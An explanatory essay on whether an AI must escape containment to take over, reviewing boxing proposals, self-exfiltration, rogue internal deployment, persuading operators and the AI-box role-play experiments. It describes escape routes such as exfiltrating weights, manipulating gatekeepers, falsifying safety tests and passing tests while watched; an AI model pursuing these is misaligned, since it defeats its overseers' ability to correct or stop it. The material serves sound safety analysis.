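# Does an AI need to escape to take over? Containment and the argument that a communication channel is enough

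## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future that people cannot take back. The worry is about as old as computing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts, traces fears of losing control of machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Some experts think such an outcome is implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously as a possible result.

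The usual story of an AI takeover has four steps. A developer builds an AI that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The AI escapes the environment its makers keep it in. It then gathers resources such as money, computing power and human help. Eventually it becomes strong enough to overpower anyone who tries to stop it. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that most discussion of the risk has followed some version of this story, and that critics can fairly object to such a specific chain of events.

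The escape premise is the claim that an AI must escape before it can take over. If it is true, good enough containment prevents takeover. Otherwise, an AI could take over without ever leaving its makers' computers, and containment would block only some of the routes.

Formal models of the risk tend to build the step in. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the route to disaster as a fault tree, the kind of diagram with which engineers trace how a nuclear plant could fail. Their tree has six conditions that must all hold at once, and "containment fails" is one of them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting runaway AI from public information, has the same order of events in the more catastrophic of its two threat models: an agent escapes its developer's control, then accumulates computing power, labour, money and infrastructure,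 and significant harm follows. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) turns the requirement into arithmetic. It scores AI systems on 29 tasks, combines the results into three factors, and multiplies them:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motives × operational capabilities × weakened control

Because the factors multiply, a system with bad motives and formidable capabilities would still score zero if its score for weakened control were zero.

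Yet none of these models requires the AI to go anywhere. Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a lead big enough to allow world domination. This includes enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with the machines. By that definition, every takeover is a failure of containment, even if the AI never left its server. *Signals in the Noise* counts scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, as a way of escaping control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* lists persuasion as one of the five aspects of weakened control. So the agreement that an AI must "escape" is partly just agreement to use the same word. The premise has content only if the environment is something definite that an AI can be inside or outside.

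### What there is to contain

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing nodes, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are useful. The file does nothing by itself. To use it, a company loads it onto servers with specialised chips, which take in text and calculate what should come next. Anyone else with the file and enough hardware could do the same.

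A bare language model turns text into more text. Developers wrap it in other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content, and often tools. To use a search tool, for example, the model writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding program runs the search and pastes the results into the model's input. A system that also has tools for running code or sending email, and that repeats this loop with little supervision, is an AI agent. Companies offer such systems to the public. They also use them in-house, called internal deployment, often before release and with wide access to the company's code and computers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell.

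The file of weights, the computers that run it, the tools and the text that reaches people are therefore separate things to control, and a developer can lose control of one while keeping control of another. Bengio and colleagues sort the relevant features of a deployment into criticality (how important the systems are that the AI deals with), access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it may do). Their examples of access include both internet connectivity and personalised conversation with chatbot users. Counting conversation as access seems right, because a customer service chatbot talks to people all day even though it has no cloud account with which to start copies of itself.

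### The basic terms

Takeover means more than losing control of one program. Bengio and colleagues speak of loss of control when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it similarly, as an operator no longer being able to prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. A stray copy on a rented server that nobody can find might fit both definitions, yet humanity could carry on much as before. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes takeover as AI systems "taking control over the future from humans", whether rapidly or by gradually accruing power. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes "a possibly violent uprising or coup". How AI systems would treat humans after a takeover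 is a further question, and Barrett and Baum give it a separate branch of their tree.

A cleaner who is told to "make the room look tidy" and pushes everything under the bed has followed the instruction but missed the intention. AI systems can be misaligned in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A misaligned system can still be under control, however. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might contain an unaligned system.

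Containment, also known as boxing or confinement, is one such measure. It means keeping an AI in an environment that limits what it can affect and whom it can reach. Rules about communication are part of containment, just as an exam hall's rules include letting candidates speak only to the invigilator. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) extends confinement beyond physical restriction to the information that crosses the boundary, and *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) treats a container as a way to enforce rules about whom the AI may communicate with and through what media. Escape, in the strict sense, means getting out of such an environment against the operators' wishes.

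An operator, or gatekeeper, is a person who reads a contained AI's output and can act on it or let the AI out. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) argues that only a very small number of people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them. It also warns that an action that releases the AI, such as plugging something in, can look harmless, especially to someone who does not know what the connection does. AI use is no longer limited to a few carefully chosen gatekeepers. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Few of them could let an AI out, but all of them read the output and can act on it.

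A communication channel is any route by which output reaches people, whether that output is text, code, a design, or a yes or no. A prisoner who may only tap once for yes and twice for no has a channel. Less obviously, an AI has one if a technician checks its performance figures each morning. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends great care even with log files and metrics once a system is intelligent enough.

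An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* presents oracles as a possible way to get safe answers without the AI directly changing the outside world. An oracle can still change the world indirectly through people who act on its answers, just as a doctor on a telephone advice line can affect callers who take the pills the doctor recommends.

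### Five things that people call escape

Writers on AI risk use the one word for quite different events.

- A program reaches a network that its operators had barred it from. The AI's actions cross the boundary, while its weights may well stay on the maker's servers, where the maker can still turn it off. Several AI agents did this in 2026.
- The weights end up on computers that the maker does not control. If an outsider copies them, this is theft. If the AI does the copying, it is self-exfiltration. The original may remain exactly where it was.
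- The AI runs unobserved on its maker's own machines. It has slipped away from the monitoring and is still in the building. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" in a 2026 risk report as a separate pathway from self-exfiltration.
- An operator releases it. The AI leaves, through a door that someone opened. Whether this is strictly an escape depends on whose wishes count, because an operator whom the AI has talked round does wish to open the door, at least for the moment. Sotala files release through manipulation under escape, and keeps "voluntarily released" for makers who free an AI for profit, on principle, out of desperation or because they trust it.
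- The AI stays put while people carry out its wishes. Sotala calls this "confined but effectively in control" and imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

A copy of the weights on someone else's computer has plainly left its environment, and so has an AI that an operator has set free. An AI that reaches a barred network has left in a looser sense, since only its ability to act extends outside. An AI running unobserved is still inside if the environment is the company's computers, but outside if the environment is the set of processes that staff watch. The adviser that stays put has not left, so it tests the escape premise. Counting it as an escape would make the premise true by definition.

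It also means that the four steps may not happen in order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count recruiting human assistance, like gaining elevated permissions, as a form of unauthorised resource acquisition. An AI that finds a willing helper through a chat window has therefore begun the third step without taking the second.

### Three claims about a channel

People who deny that an AI must escape to take over often say that a communication channel is enough. That claim can mean three things, and there is a different kind of evidence for each.

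The most modest claim is that a channel gives an AI some influence. Hardly anyone disputes this, and researchers can measure the influence by showing people AI-generated text and recording changes in their opinions or behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that in experimental settings AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. Researchers have not settled how large and lasting the effect is, or whether it extends from opinions to actions that involve sacrifice or risk.

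A stronger claim is that a communication channel is enough for an AI to get itself released. The evidence for this is thinner and more unusual, and includes the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes the studies of this human side of containment as informal, but treats them as a reason to think the problem is difficult. Even if the claim is true, an AI may still need to escape to take over, because persuading someone to release it is a way of escaping, as exploiting a software flaw would be.

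Only the boldest claim, that a communication channel is enough for takeover whether or not the AI is released, directly contradicts the premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes this claim to people who expect a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to slip out of control. On their view, merely letting such a system send emails or write tweets "gives it vast power over the world", and it could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. This is the persuasion version of the argument, in which the AI talks its operators into doing what it wants. In the useful-answer version, the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone. Its defenders hold that people who act on an AI's answers because the answers are good have already given it influence over the world. No laboratory can stage a takeover to test the two versions, so the case must rest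 mainly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, with some help from smaller experiments and history.

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next. A reader whose opinion shifts by a few points may have no power to release the AI. If the AI is released, people may still notice and resist it. A takeover through advice alone would not require release, but many people would have to follow the advice for a long time without correcting course, and a single experiment on persuasion cannot show that they would.

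Uuk and colleagues produced the one systematic grading of this evidence, assessing 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated persuasion "weakly plausible", meaning that the findings point towards the capability but have significant flaws. Autonomous replication is the ability to make and run copies of itself, which an AI would want once outside. They rated it only "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. So the evidence for persuasion was slightly better than the evidence for replication, at least for models released up to mid-2025, which were already a generation old when the review appeared. The ratings describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study scored high on external validity, the degree to which a result should hold outside the experiment. The review also leaves out passive loss of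 control, in which people hand over decisions without any persuasion because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors.

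## The case that escape is the step that matters

The best argument for putting containment first is that it lets people correct mistakes. Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI systems has been planting errors in the code it writes. If the system runs only on the company's own computers, staff can stop it the same day, read its logs and go back to an earlier version. If copies are running on strangers' machines in several countries, staff can't do any of this and may not know how many copies exist.

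Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made this argument in 2023 in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. He counts a model as under its owner's control if the owner can take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. He suggests that, for the near future, control depends on whether the model runs on the owner's servers. Legal ownership would not help much after an escape. The owner could write to whoever runs the machines the model is now on, but they might not reply, or might refuse, and without their help the owner would struggle to stop the model quickly.

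Escape is also very hard to reverse. Leike thinks exfiltration is probably impossible to undo, because a model's weights are so easy to copy and it is so hard to find every last backup.

A model that stays on its owner's servers could still do damage before anyone noticed, but once someone does notice, the owner can stop the damage from growing. Leike therefore treats self-exfiltration as the key question about misaligned models, ahead of persuasion, long-term planning and other alarming abilities.

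Focusing on escape also has practical advantages. AI companies already want to guard their weights as intellectual property, so they have a reason to prevent escape even if they care little about safety. They can also test their defenses by checking whether a model can find flaws in the software that protects the weights or persuade real engineers to copy them. The model's motives matter less if it can do neither. Otherwise, the company has to show that the model would not seriously try, which is much harder.

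Leike writes that a model could escape by persuading an employee, tricking an employee, or exploiting a security flaw. So conversation is a hazard even in this argument, but only as a means of escape.

### From the sealed laboratory to the test chamber

The hope that people could lock up a dangerous technology and still benefit from it is older than modern AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described a "sealed assembler lab" for molecular machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that the design takes advantage of the machines' tiny size. A space of a few cubic microns, too small to see, would be a roomy laboratory for them. At their scale, a wall one centimetre thick would be like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a spark of static electricity could burn up everything inside.

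Drexler hoped to treat superhuman AI in a similar way. According to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, Drexler argued that people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine and use their results safely. This assumes that people can tell whether a result is safe to use. Researchers can study molecular machines without letting them out of the laboratory, but a superhuman AI is useful only if its results come out. Vinge replied that a much faster mind could give advice that secretly helped it get free.

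In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, could be "leakproof". He proposed developing AI inside a simulated world and limiting the information that passes in and out. Researchers would watch from outside and decide whether the AI was safe to let into the real world. This assumes that they can learn enough by watching, and that the AI learns little about them in the meantime. Chalmers conceded that a perfect seal would defeat the purpose, because researchers can't observe the AI without receiving information from it. He also expected that an AI far more intelligent than humans would get out if it could communicate with them and wanted to leave.

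Two years later, in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated this worry as a computer security problem. Security engineers had been studying how to stop programs from leaking the data they handle since the 1970s. Yampolskiy asked how to stop an AI from exchanging any information that the people in charge had not authorised, including through hidden channels. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* credits this work with a scale that grades communication by how much information gets through, and with a protocol for keeping secret messages out of an AI's answers. The approach assumes that the people in charge can recognise every channel and judge which messages are harmless. Yampolskiy hoped only that better confinement might delay the harm while humanity got some benefit from superintelligence.

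Also in 2012, *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined ways to keep an AI as an oracle, which may only answer questions. These ranged from physical isolation to shaping what the AI wants, and the paper called the results "generally discouraging". It found that physical barriers were worth having in every case but were not enough, and that other methods were insufficient or even dangerous. It warned in particular against naively relying on a simulated world, Chalmers's main tool.

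Even so, they judged an oracle safer than an unrestricted AI. Getting accurate answers from a boxed system is a strictly simpler problem than making a system safe in everything it might do. Boxing also strengthens some of the other methods, since developers trying to shape an AI's goals are better off if it is confined while they work, assuming the box holds until they finish.

Drexler had been thinking about how to manage untrustworthy AI since about 1990. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he published a scheme that restricts what the system knows. He assumes that AI can already build AI better than itself, that nobody understands how the resulting systems work, and that people will use them anyway.

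The developers first have such a system write the smallest program that can still learn almost anything, with size measured by minimum description length (MDL). The smallest program leaves out vocabulary, history and biology because they take up a lot of room and a good learner can pick them up later. It should leave out plans about the outside world for the same reason. The developers then teach copies of this program one narrow subject each, and can reset a copy after each task so that it does not accumulate knowledge. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft might know a great deal about heat and airflow and nothing about language or politics. It would receive engineering problems and return engineering specifications.

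The scheme works only if the ability to build better AI arrives before the AI itself becomes a dangerous agent, or if developers can go back to a version saved before that point. Drexler concedes that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system will infer from a little everyday knowledge, and that safe specialists could combine into a risky whole. He presents the scheme as a transitional measure that would give people more time to study long-term control.

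In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reached a similar view of containment in general. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They considered confinement and oracles among the most promising responses for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred AI that learns human values or has a human-like design.

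Yampolskiy then returned to the subject with James Babcock and János Kramár in *The AGI Containment Problem*, which gives an example of how an AI could break out without any wish for freedom. Suppose researchers train a very capable system to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, and the system could use such a bug to set its score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the surrounding software can record bigger numbers, the system could get a higher score by exploiting a flaw in that software too. After these two break-outs, each with an enormous reward, the system would be running code directly on a server, where it might discover the internet and other Mario games with low scores to raise.

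The paper calls for a container that keeps such a system in, prevents it from altering the logs that researchers read, and lets researchers repeat a test exactly and wipe the hardware clean afterwards. The container also needs tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves, and the system must not be able to remove them or study them closely. An air gap, meaning physical disconnection from the internet, does little to meet most of these requirements. For example, an AI on an isolated computer could still falsify the results of its own safety test.

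No existing tool met all the requirements, so the paper recommends several layers of protection, each with different weaknesses. It also grades containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much trouble for them as using a software library, while heavy containment severely limits what they can do with the AI, for example by allowing it only a few multiple-choice answers. For the AI research of 2016, the authors thought that nothing beyond light containment was necessary or likely to be widely adopted.

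*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* followed a year later with a more detailed plan. Its authors checked major sandboxing and virtualisation products, which fence off a program from the rest of a computer, and found that every one had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They doubted that any of these products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than a human's. They called containment "not a long-term solution", meant to give researchers a safe place to build an AI that does not need containing because it has learned what people value and helps its makers find and fix its faults.

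Drexler's confined machines were supposed to do useful work behind their barriers, whereas this container holds an AI only until it passes its tests. That is sensible, but it weakens the claim that good containment prevents takeover, because the container protects people only during the tests. Afterwards, safety depends on whether the tests gave the right answer. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is looking for. A test may also be unsafe, and researchers may have to run it to find out.

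### What the escape premise assumes

The escape premise can be true of one AI in one laboratory and still be a poor guide to preventing takeover. For containment to do that job, five things have to hold:

1. The AI starts out contained.
2. A contained AI is powerless.
3. Leaving brings it power.
4. Its operators want to keep it in.
5. Nobody else runs an equally capable AI uncontained.

An AI that has never been contained does not need to escape. The containment papers mostly concern a new system in a laboratory, where researchers can unplug the network cable and choose who talks to it. Many AI systems now operate on the internet and deal with the public. Even a laboratory system might start out with little containment, because, as *The AGI Containment Problem* notes, the first AI with human-level general intelligence could emerge unexpectedly from an experiment that nobody thought needed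 special precautions.

Leike's version of the argument holds up better against this than the older ones do. It requires only that the weights stay on the owner's servers, and a commercial chatbot's weights can stay there while it talks to people all over the world. But this is a much weaker kind of containment, because the owner can still shut the AI down but gives up most of the limits on whom it can reach and what it can affect.

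The premise that escape is the step that matters assumes that a contained AI is too weak to take over from where it is. If it can gain enough influence through its answers, it doesn't need to escape, and the premise is false. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one way this could happen without the AI's weights being copied elsewhere. AI systems that begin as obedient tools make more and more of the decisions, people come to rely on them, and replacing them gets harder over time, even if they stop being obedient.

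The off switch also has limits. Deleting a model stops it from producing more output, but doesn't undo what people have already done with its output. If engineers have built a power station the model designed, the station will still be there. And if a hospital or an army can no longer function without the model, its owner may be technically able to turn it off but not dare to.

Escape deserves this much attention only if it also gives the AI power. A copy of the weights on a forgotten disk may be impossible to recall, but it is no threat until it runs. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, argues that early writers on AI boxing pictured an ordinary program that could hide on almost any computer. He roughly estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty of Nvidia's B300 chips. Relatively few data centres could host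 it, and their owners would notice it occupying millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

Goedecke does not find this wholly reassuring, because an AI whose weights became public as an open model could rely on other people to pay for the hardware. Leike also expects an escaped model to fall behind newer ones, though he thinks it could still cause a lot of trouble. If escaping gives an AI only a little more power, it might be a serious crime or a lasting nuisance without being a step towards takeover. Guarding the weights would still be worthwhile, but we could infer much less about the likelihood of a takeover from how well they were guarded.

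Containment also depends on operators who want to keep the AI contained. If they choose to release it, stronger security makes no difference. The AI might persuade them to release it, but they also have reasons of their own, because strict containment makes an AI less useful. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns that a researcher who finds a restriction inconvenient may break something vital to get around it, and *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may accidentally bridge an air gap while fixing a technical fault. Some companies go further and publish their models' weights. Leike remarks that an open model has in effect been exfiltrated from the day of its release.

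Finally, a container protects people only from the AI inside it. If one company keeps its system under perfect control while a competitor connects an equally capable one to everything, a takeover could still happen. Vinge expected competition to push developers toward fewer restrictions, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related argument that the more developers there are, the more risks each is likely to take, on the reasoning that if they hold back, somebody else will not.

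The proposals from Chalmers to Babcock and his colleagues concentrate on whether a container can hold, and they pay surprisingly little attention to AIs in other laboratories. A reader could easily conclude that a secure container would keep everyone safe. The most common objection in informal debate, that nobody can box something smarter than themselves, also overlooks other laboratories and leads people to discuss how clever an AI would have to be to get out. The simpler objection, that a perfect box in one laboratory does nothing about the laboratory next door, gets much less attention.

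One possible defence is that the specialists knew this all along. On this account, letting several organisations each have an oracle for a long time would itself be a catastrophe, and no serious researcher was proposing it. Researchers were asking whether a single careful group that had the world's only oracle for perhaps six months could use it to make the world safe before anyone else caught up. They may have avoided putting it this way in their papers because a plan for one project to gain a decisive lead over everyone else sounds a lot like a request to let that project run the world.

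Some researchers may well have privately believed this, and it makes their work on oracles easier to understand. It also means the box has to prevent takeover for only a few months, rather than indefinitely, while the people outside use the AI's answers to change the world on a huge scale. The plan therefore needs a contained AI to be powerful through its answers, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that it is powerless until it leaves. If the oracle is misaligned and its answers are subtly wrong, the people outside could carry out the AI's plan while believing it was their own.

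## The case that talking to an operator is enough

An operator who can release an AI is part of what contains it. Engineers can test a lock or a firewall against known attacks, but nobody knows how to certify that a person will go on saying no. The persuasion version of the channel argument starts from this weakness. Spelled out in full, it goes:

1. A contained AI has goals that it could pursue better if its operators did something they currently intend not to do.
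2. At least one operator reads what the AI writes.
3. The AI is good enough at understanding and influencing people to change that operator's mind.
4. The operator can act on the change of mind before anyone else steps in.
5. What the operator does leads to AI control over humanity's future that people cannot take back.

Therefore, an AI could take over by talking, even if its container has no technical flaw.

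Few people would dispute the argument's first two premises, that almost any misaligned AI would have some use for a cooperative operator and that an AI is not much use to anyone if nobody reads its output. Most of the debate has been about whether the AI could change the operator's mind. Writers have said much less about whether colleagues would step in, or how one person's help could grow into a takeover, although the conclusion depends just as much on both.

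### More time to think

Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves in the AI's place, shut in their own house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At a ratio of a million to one, one day for the jailers is about 2,700 years for the prisoner. If a jailer stops for one minute to think over a suggestion, the prisoner has almost two years to prepare for the reply.

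The prisoner in this story thinks faster than the jailers but is no cleverer. Vinge called such a mind "weak superhumanity" and warned against expecting too much from speed alone. A dog's mind might run at enormous speed for a thousand years and never reach a human insight. Extra time helps only with problems that a mind could eventually solve. Persuasion is such a problem for a human prisoner, since people persuade each other every day, so the argument still holds.

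A bigger difficulty is that the prisoner, however fast it thinks, learns about the jailers only as fast as they type. At forty words a minute, a jailer who typed without a break for two hours would produce 4,800 words, about the length of a long magazine article, while the prisoner lived through 228 years. A con artist can watch a victim's face and change course within seconds, whereas Vinge's prisoner has centuries to plan but very little information to base a plan on.

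### Learning a lot from a little

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligence, argued that an intelligent enough mind could manage with very little information. The essay is a story in which humanity takes the place of the contained AI.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one change a second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. The next batch arrives ten years later. Scientists work out that each batch is a picture of objects in a universe with different physics, and after thousands of years they make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock".

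People conclude that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures are slow and not very intelligent. They study the creatures' psychology, pretend to be stupid themselves, and persuade the creatures to connect them to the local equivalent of the internet. They then arrange to build their own machines in the outside world. The creatures never suspect anything during this process, which takes half a billion years of humanity's time and three days of theirs.

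Half a billion years pass for these humans in three of their jailers' days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster, a ratio 60,000 times larger than Vinge's. The half-hour in which they learn their jailers' psychology and talk their way online would last about three and a half million years for them. So the story isn't evidence of what a moderately faster AI could do.

Yudkowsky uses the story to make a serious point about how much can be learned from evidence. On average, one bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty such bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million. Each picture in the story holds millions of bits. Yudkowsky thinks that even Einstein came nowhere near this limit. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

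This kind of inference works better for physics than for people. A falling apple is evidence about gravity because gravity acts on every apple in the same way, but it is not evidence about whether a particular operator is in debt. Yudkowsky concedes the general principle that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. Much of human psychology is common to everyone, and an AI might work that part out from a few conversations, but persuading a particular operator may depend on facts the AI has no way of learning.

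### The claim about a text-only terminal

Yudkowsky made his best-known claim about containment in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a post to a mailing list. The post describes a conversation he expected readers to recognise. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that humans are not secure, and that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through text alone. The first person is not persuaded and answers that they can always say no.

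Yudkowsky answers that the AI would make the operator want to let it out. Operators who promise to say no are assuming that they will still want to keep that promise after hours of conversation. He has also argued that when people can't imagine an argument that would change their mind, they have learned only that they couldn't find one, just as a chess beginner can't imagine the move with which a grandmaster will win.

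But greater skill does not help in every game. A careful beginner can draw at noughts and crosses against anyone. Much of the disagreement about the text-only terminal is about whether saying no to the AI is more like chess or noughts and crosses. The answer probably depends on how much the AI can say. An AI, however intelligent, could do little with a one-letter message but much more with several months of conversation.

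Another member of the list, Colin Hales, objected that an AI able to understand its jailer that well would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose training an AI with exposure to the outside world and boxing it afterwards. Today's language models are made in roughly this way. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone decides whom they may talk to, so they don't have to work out human nature from a small amount of indirect evidence.

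### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself instead of continuing to argue. Two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may resolve beforehand, as firmly as they like, not to let the AI out. If they don't let it out, the AI player pays them.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both men let the AI out, although they could have earned the money by typing "no" for two hours.

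After these two games, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules for anyone who wanted to try:

- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The imaginary AI can promise the gatekeeper the moon, but the person playing it can't promise them $100.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the agreed time is up. They may resist by any means they like, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character.
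- If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is, and both treat the cure as real.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint does not count as a win, even if a real AI could use the blueprint to get loose.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree to.

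When a member of the list suggested that the AI player could lie or break the rules, Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI player wins only when the gatekeeper sends a message announcing that they let the AI out, so any cheating would need the gatekeeper's consent. His stated aim was only to show that people were wrong when they said they could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to persuade them. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance, he wrote, that would have been a fair answer too.

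### The games on record

People then began offering Yudkowsky far more money, in one case $5,000, if he could get out. He played three more games after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. His final record was three wins and two losses.

Other people played the game, often with their own variations. Tuxedage, a member of the same online community, describes two games from 2013 in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Yudkowsky's rules allow a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message or browse other websites while the AI player talks, and Tuxedage banned both. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes playing against a housemate, Ra, in separate rooms and with no money at stake. *I played as AI in AI Box,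 and it was generally frustrating* and *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* describe games from the AI player's side.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Did the gatekeeper release the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Three later opponents | One did, two did not |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | No |
| Tuxedage | Six games in 2013, including one with SoundLogic | In three games out of six |
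| Ra | Datawitch | Yes |
| Writer of the "frustrating" account | Anonymous | No |
| Writer of the "gatekeeper victory" account | DaemonicSigil | No |

That makes seven releases in fifteen games, but the real rate is almost certainly lower. In 2013 Tuxedage knew of many games but hardly any winning AI players besides Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, and described wins as the exception. Games in which one player simply refuses for two hours are uneventful, and most players probably never wrote theirs up.

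### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky rightly calls the results anecdotal. Three releases in five games would be weak evidence even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, because the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. The actual gatekeepers were self-selected people who followed debates about superintelligence, felt confident enough to play, and accepted the terms. For two of the later games, Tuxedage chose the highest bidders as opponents and lost both times.

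Nobody outside the games can tell how determined the gatekeepers were. Hal Finney (2002) called the first results fascinating in his mailing-list reply *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, but asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that readers could see how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

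The only gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the higher-stakes games later gave an explanation that supports Finney's doubts. This gatekeeper had intended to be indifferent to the money and was curious about Yudkowsky's methods, and thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a serious reason outside the game to win. Yudkowsky's two subsequent losses fit this explanation, although two games are hardly enough to confirm it.

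The effect of money could also mean that a game without stakes is the more realistic one. A gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake has a reason to refuse even when convinced that releasing the AI would be best for the imaginary world, while a real operator convinced of the same thing might not hesitate. I find this only half persuasive as a defence of the low-stakes results, because a real operator would still have a job, colleagues and quite possibly the survival of humanity to consider, and so much more reason for caution than somebody who stands to lose $10.

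All of this is harder to settle because Yudkowsky refused to publish the conversations. He expected readers to say that they would not have fallen for that. He had a point, since an AI player who knew those readers would have tried something else on them. But the secrecy also makes it harder to rule out explanations that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a gatekeeper who thinks the public takes the risk too lightly has a reason to lose, because a loss makes the risk look more serious. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way".

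Some people doubt that the games took place at all. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread begun by Byzantine Laser, one contributor who works as a scientist suspected a hoax. Another, Arenamontanus, knew some of the players and vouched for their sincerity, but agreed that somebody ought to run the experiment properly and publish it. A hoax seems unlikely, because Yudkowsky reported his own defeats and somebody who read the log of Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic confirmed that both had kept to the rules. But even if the players were honest, the experiments may have been flawed in ways that outsiders can't check.

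The rules also protect the AI player, because the gatekeeper must keep talking and the AI player can't lose before the time is up. But a real operator could end the conversation at the first request for freedom and report it. This gives a real AI a reason not to ask, because a failed attempt would reveal its goals. Yudkowsky later proposed a harder version in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED". He thought he would have a decent chance of winning as the AI, but has not tested this.

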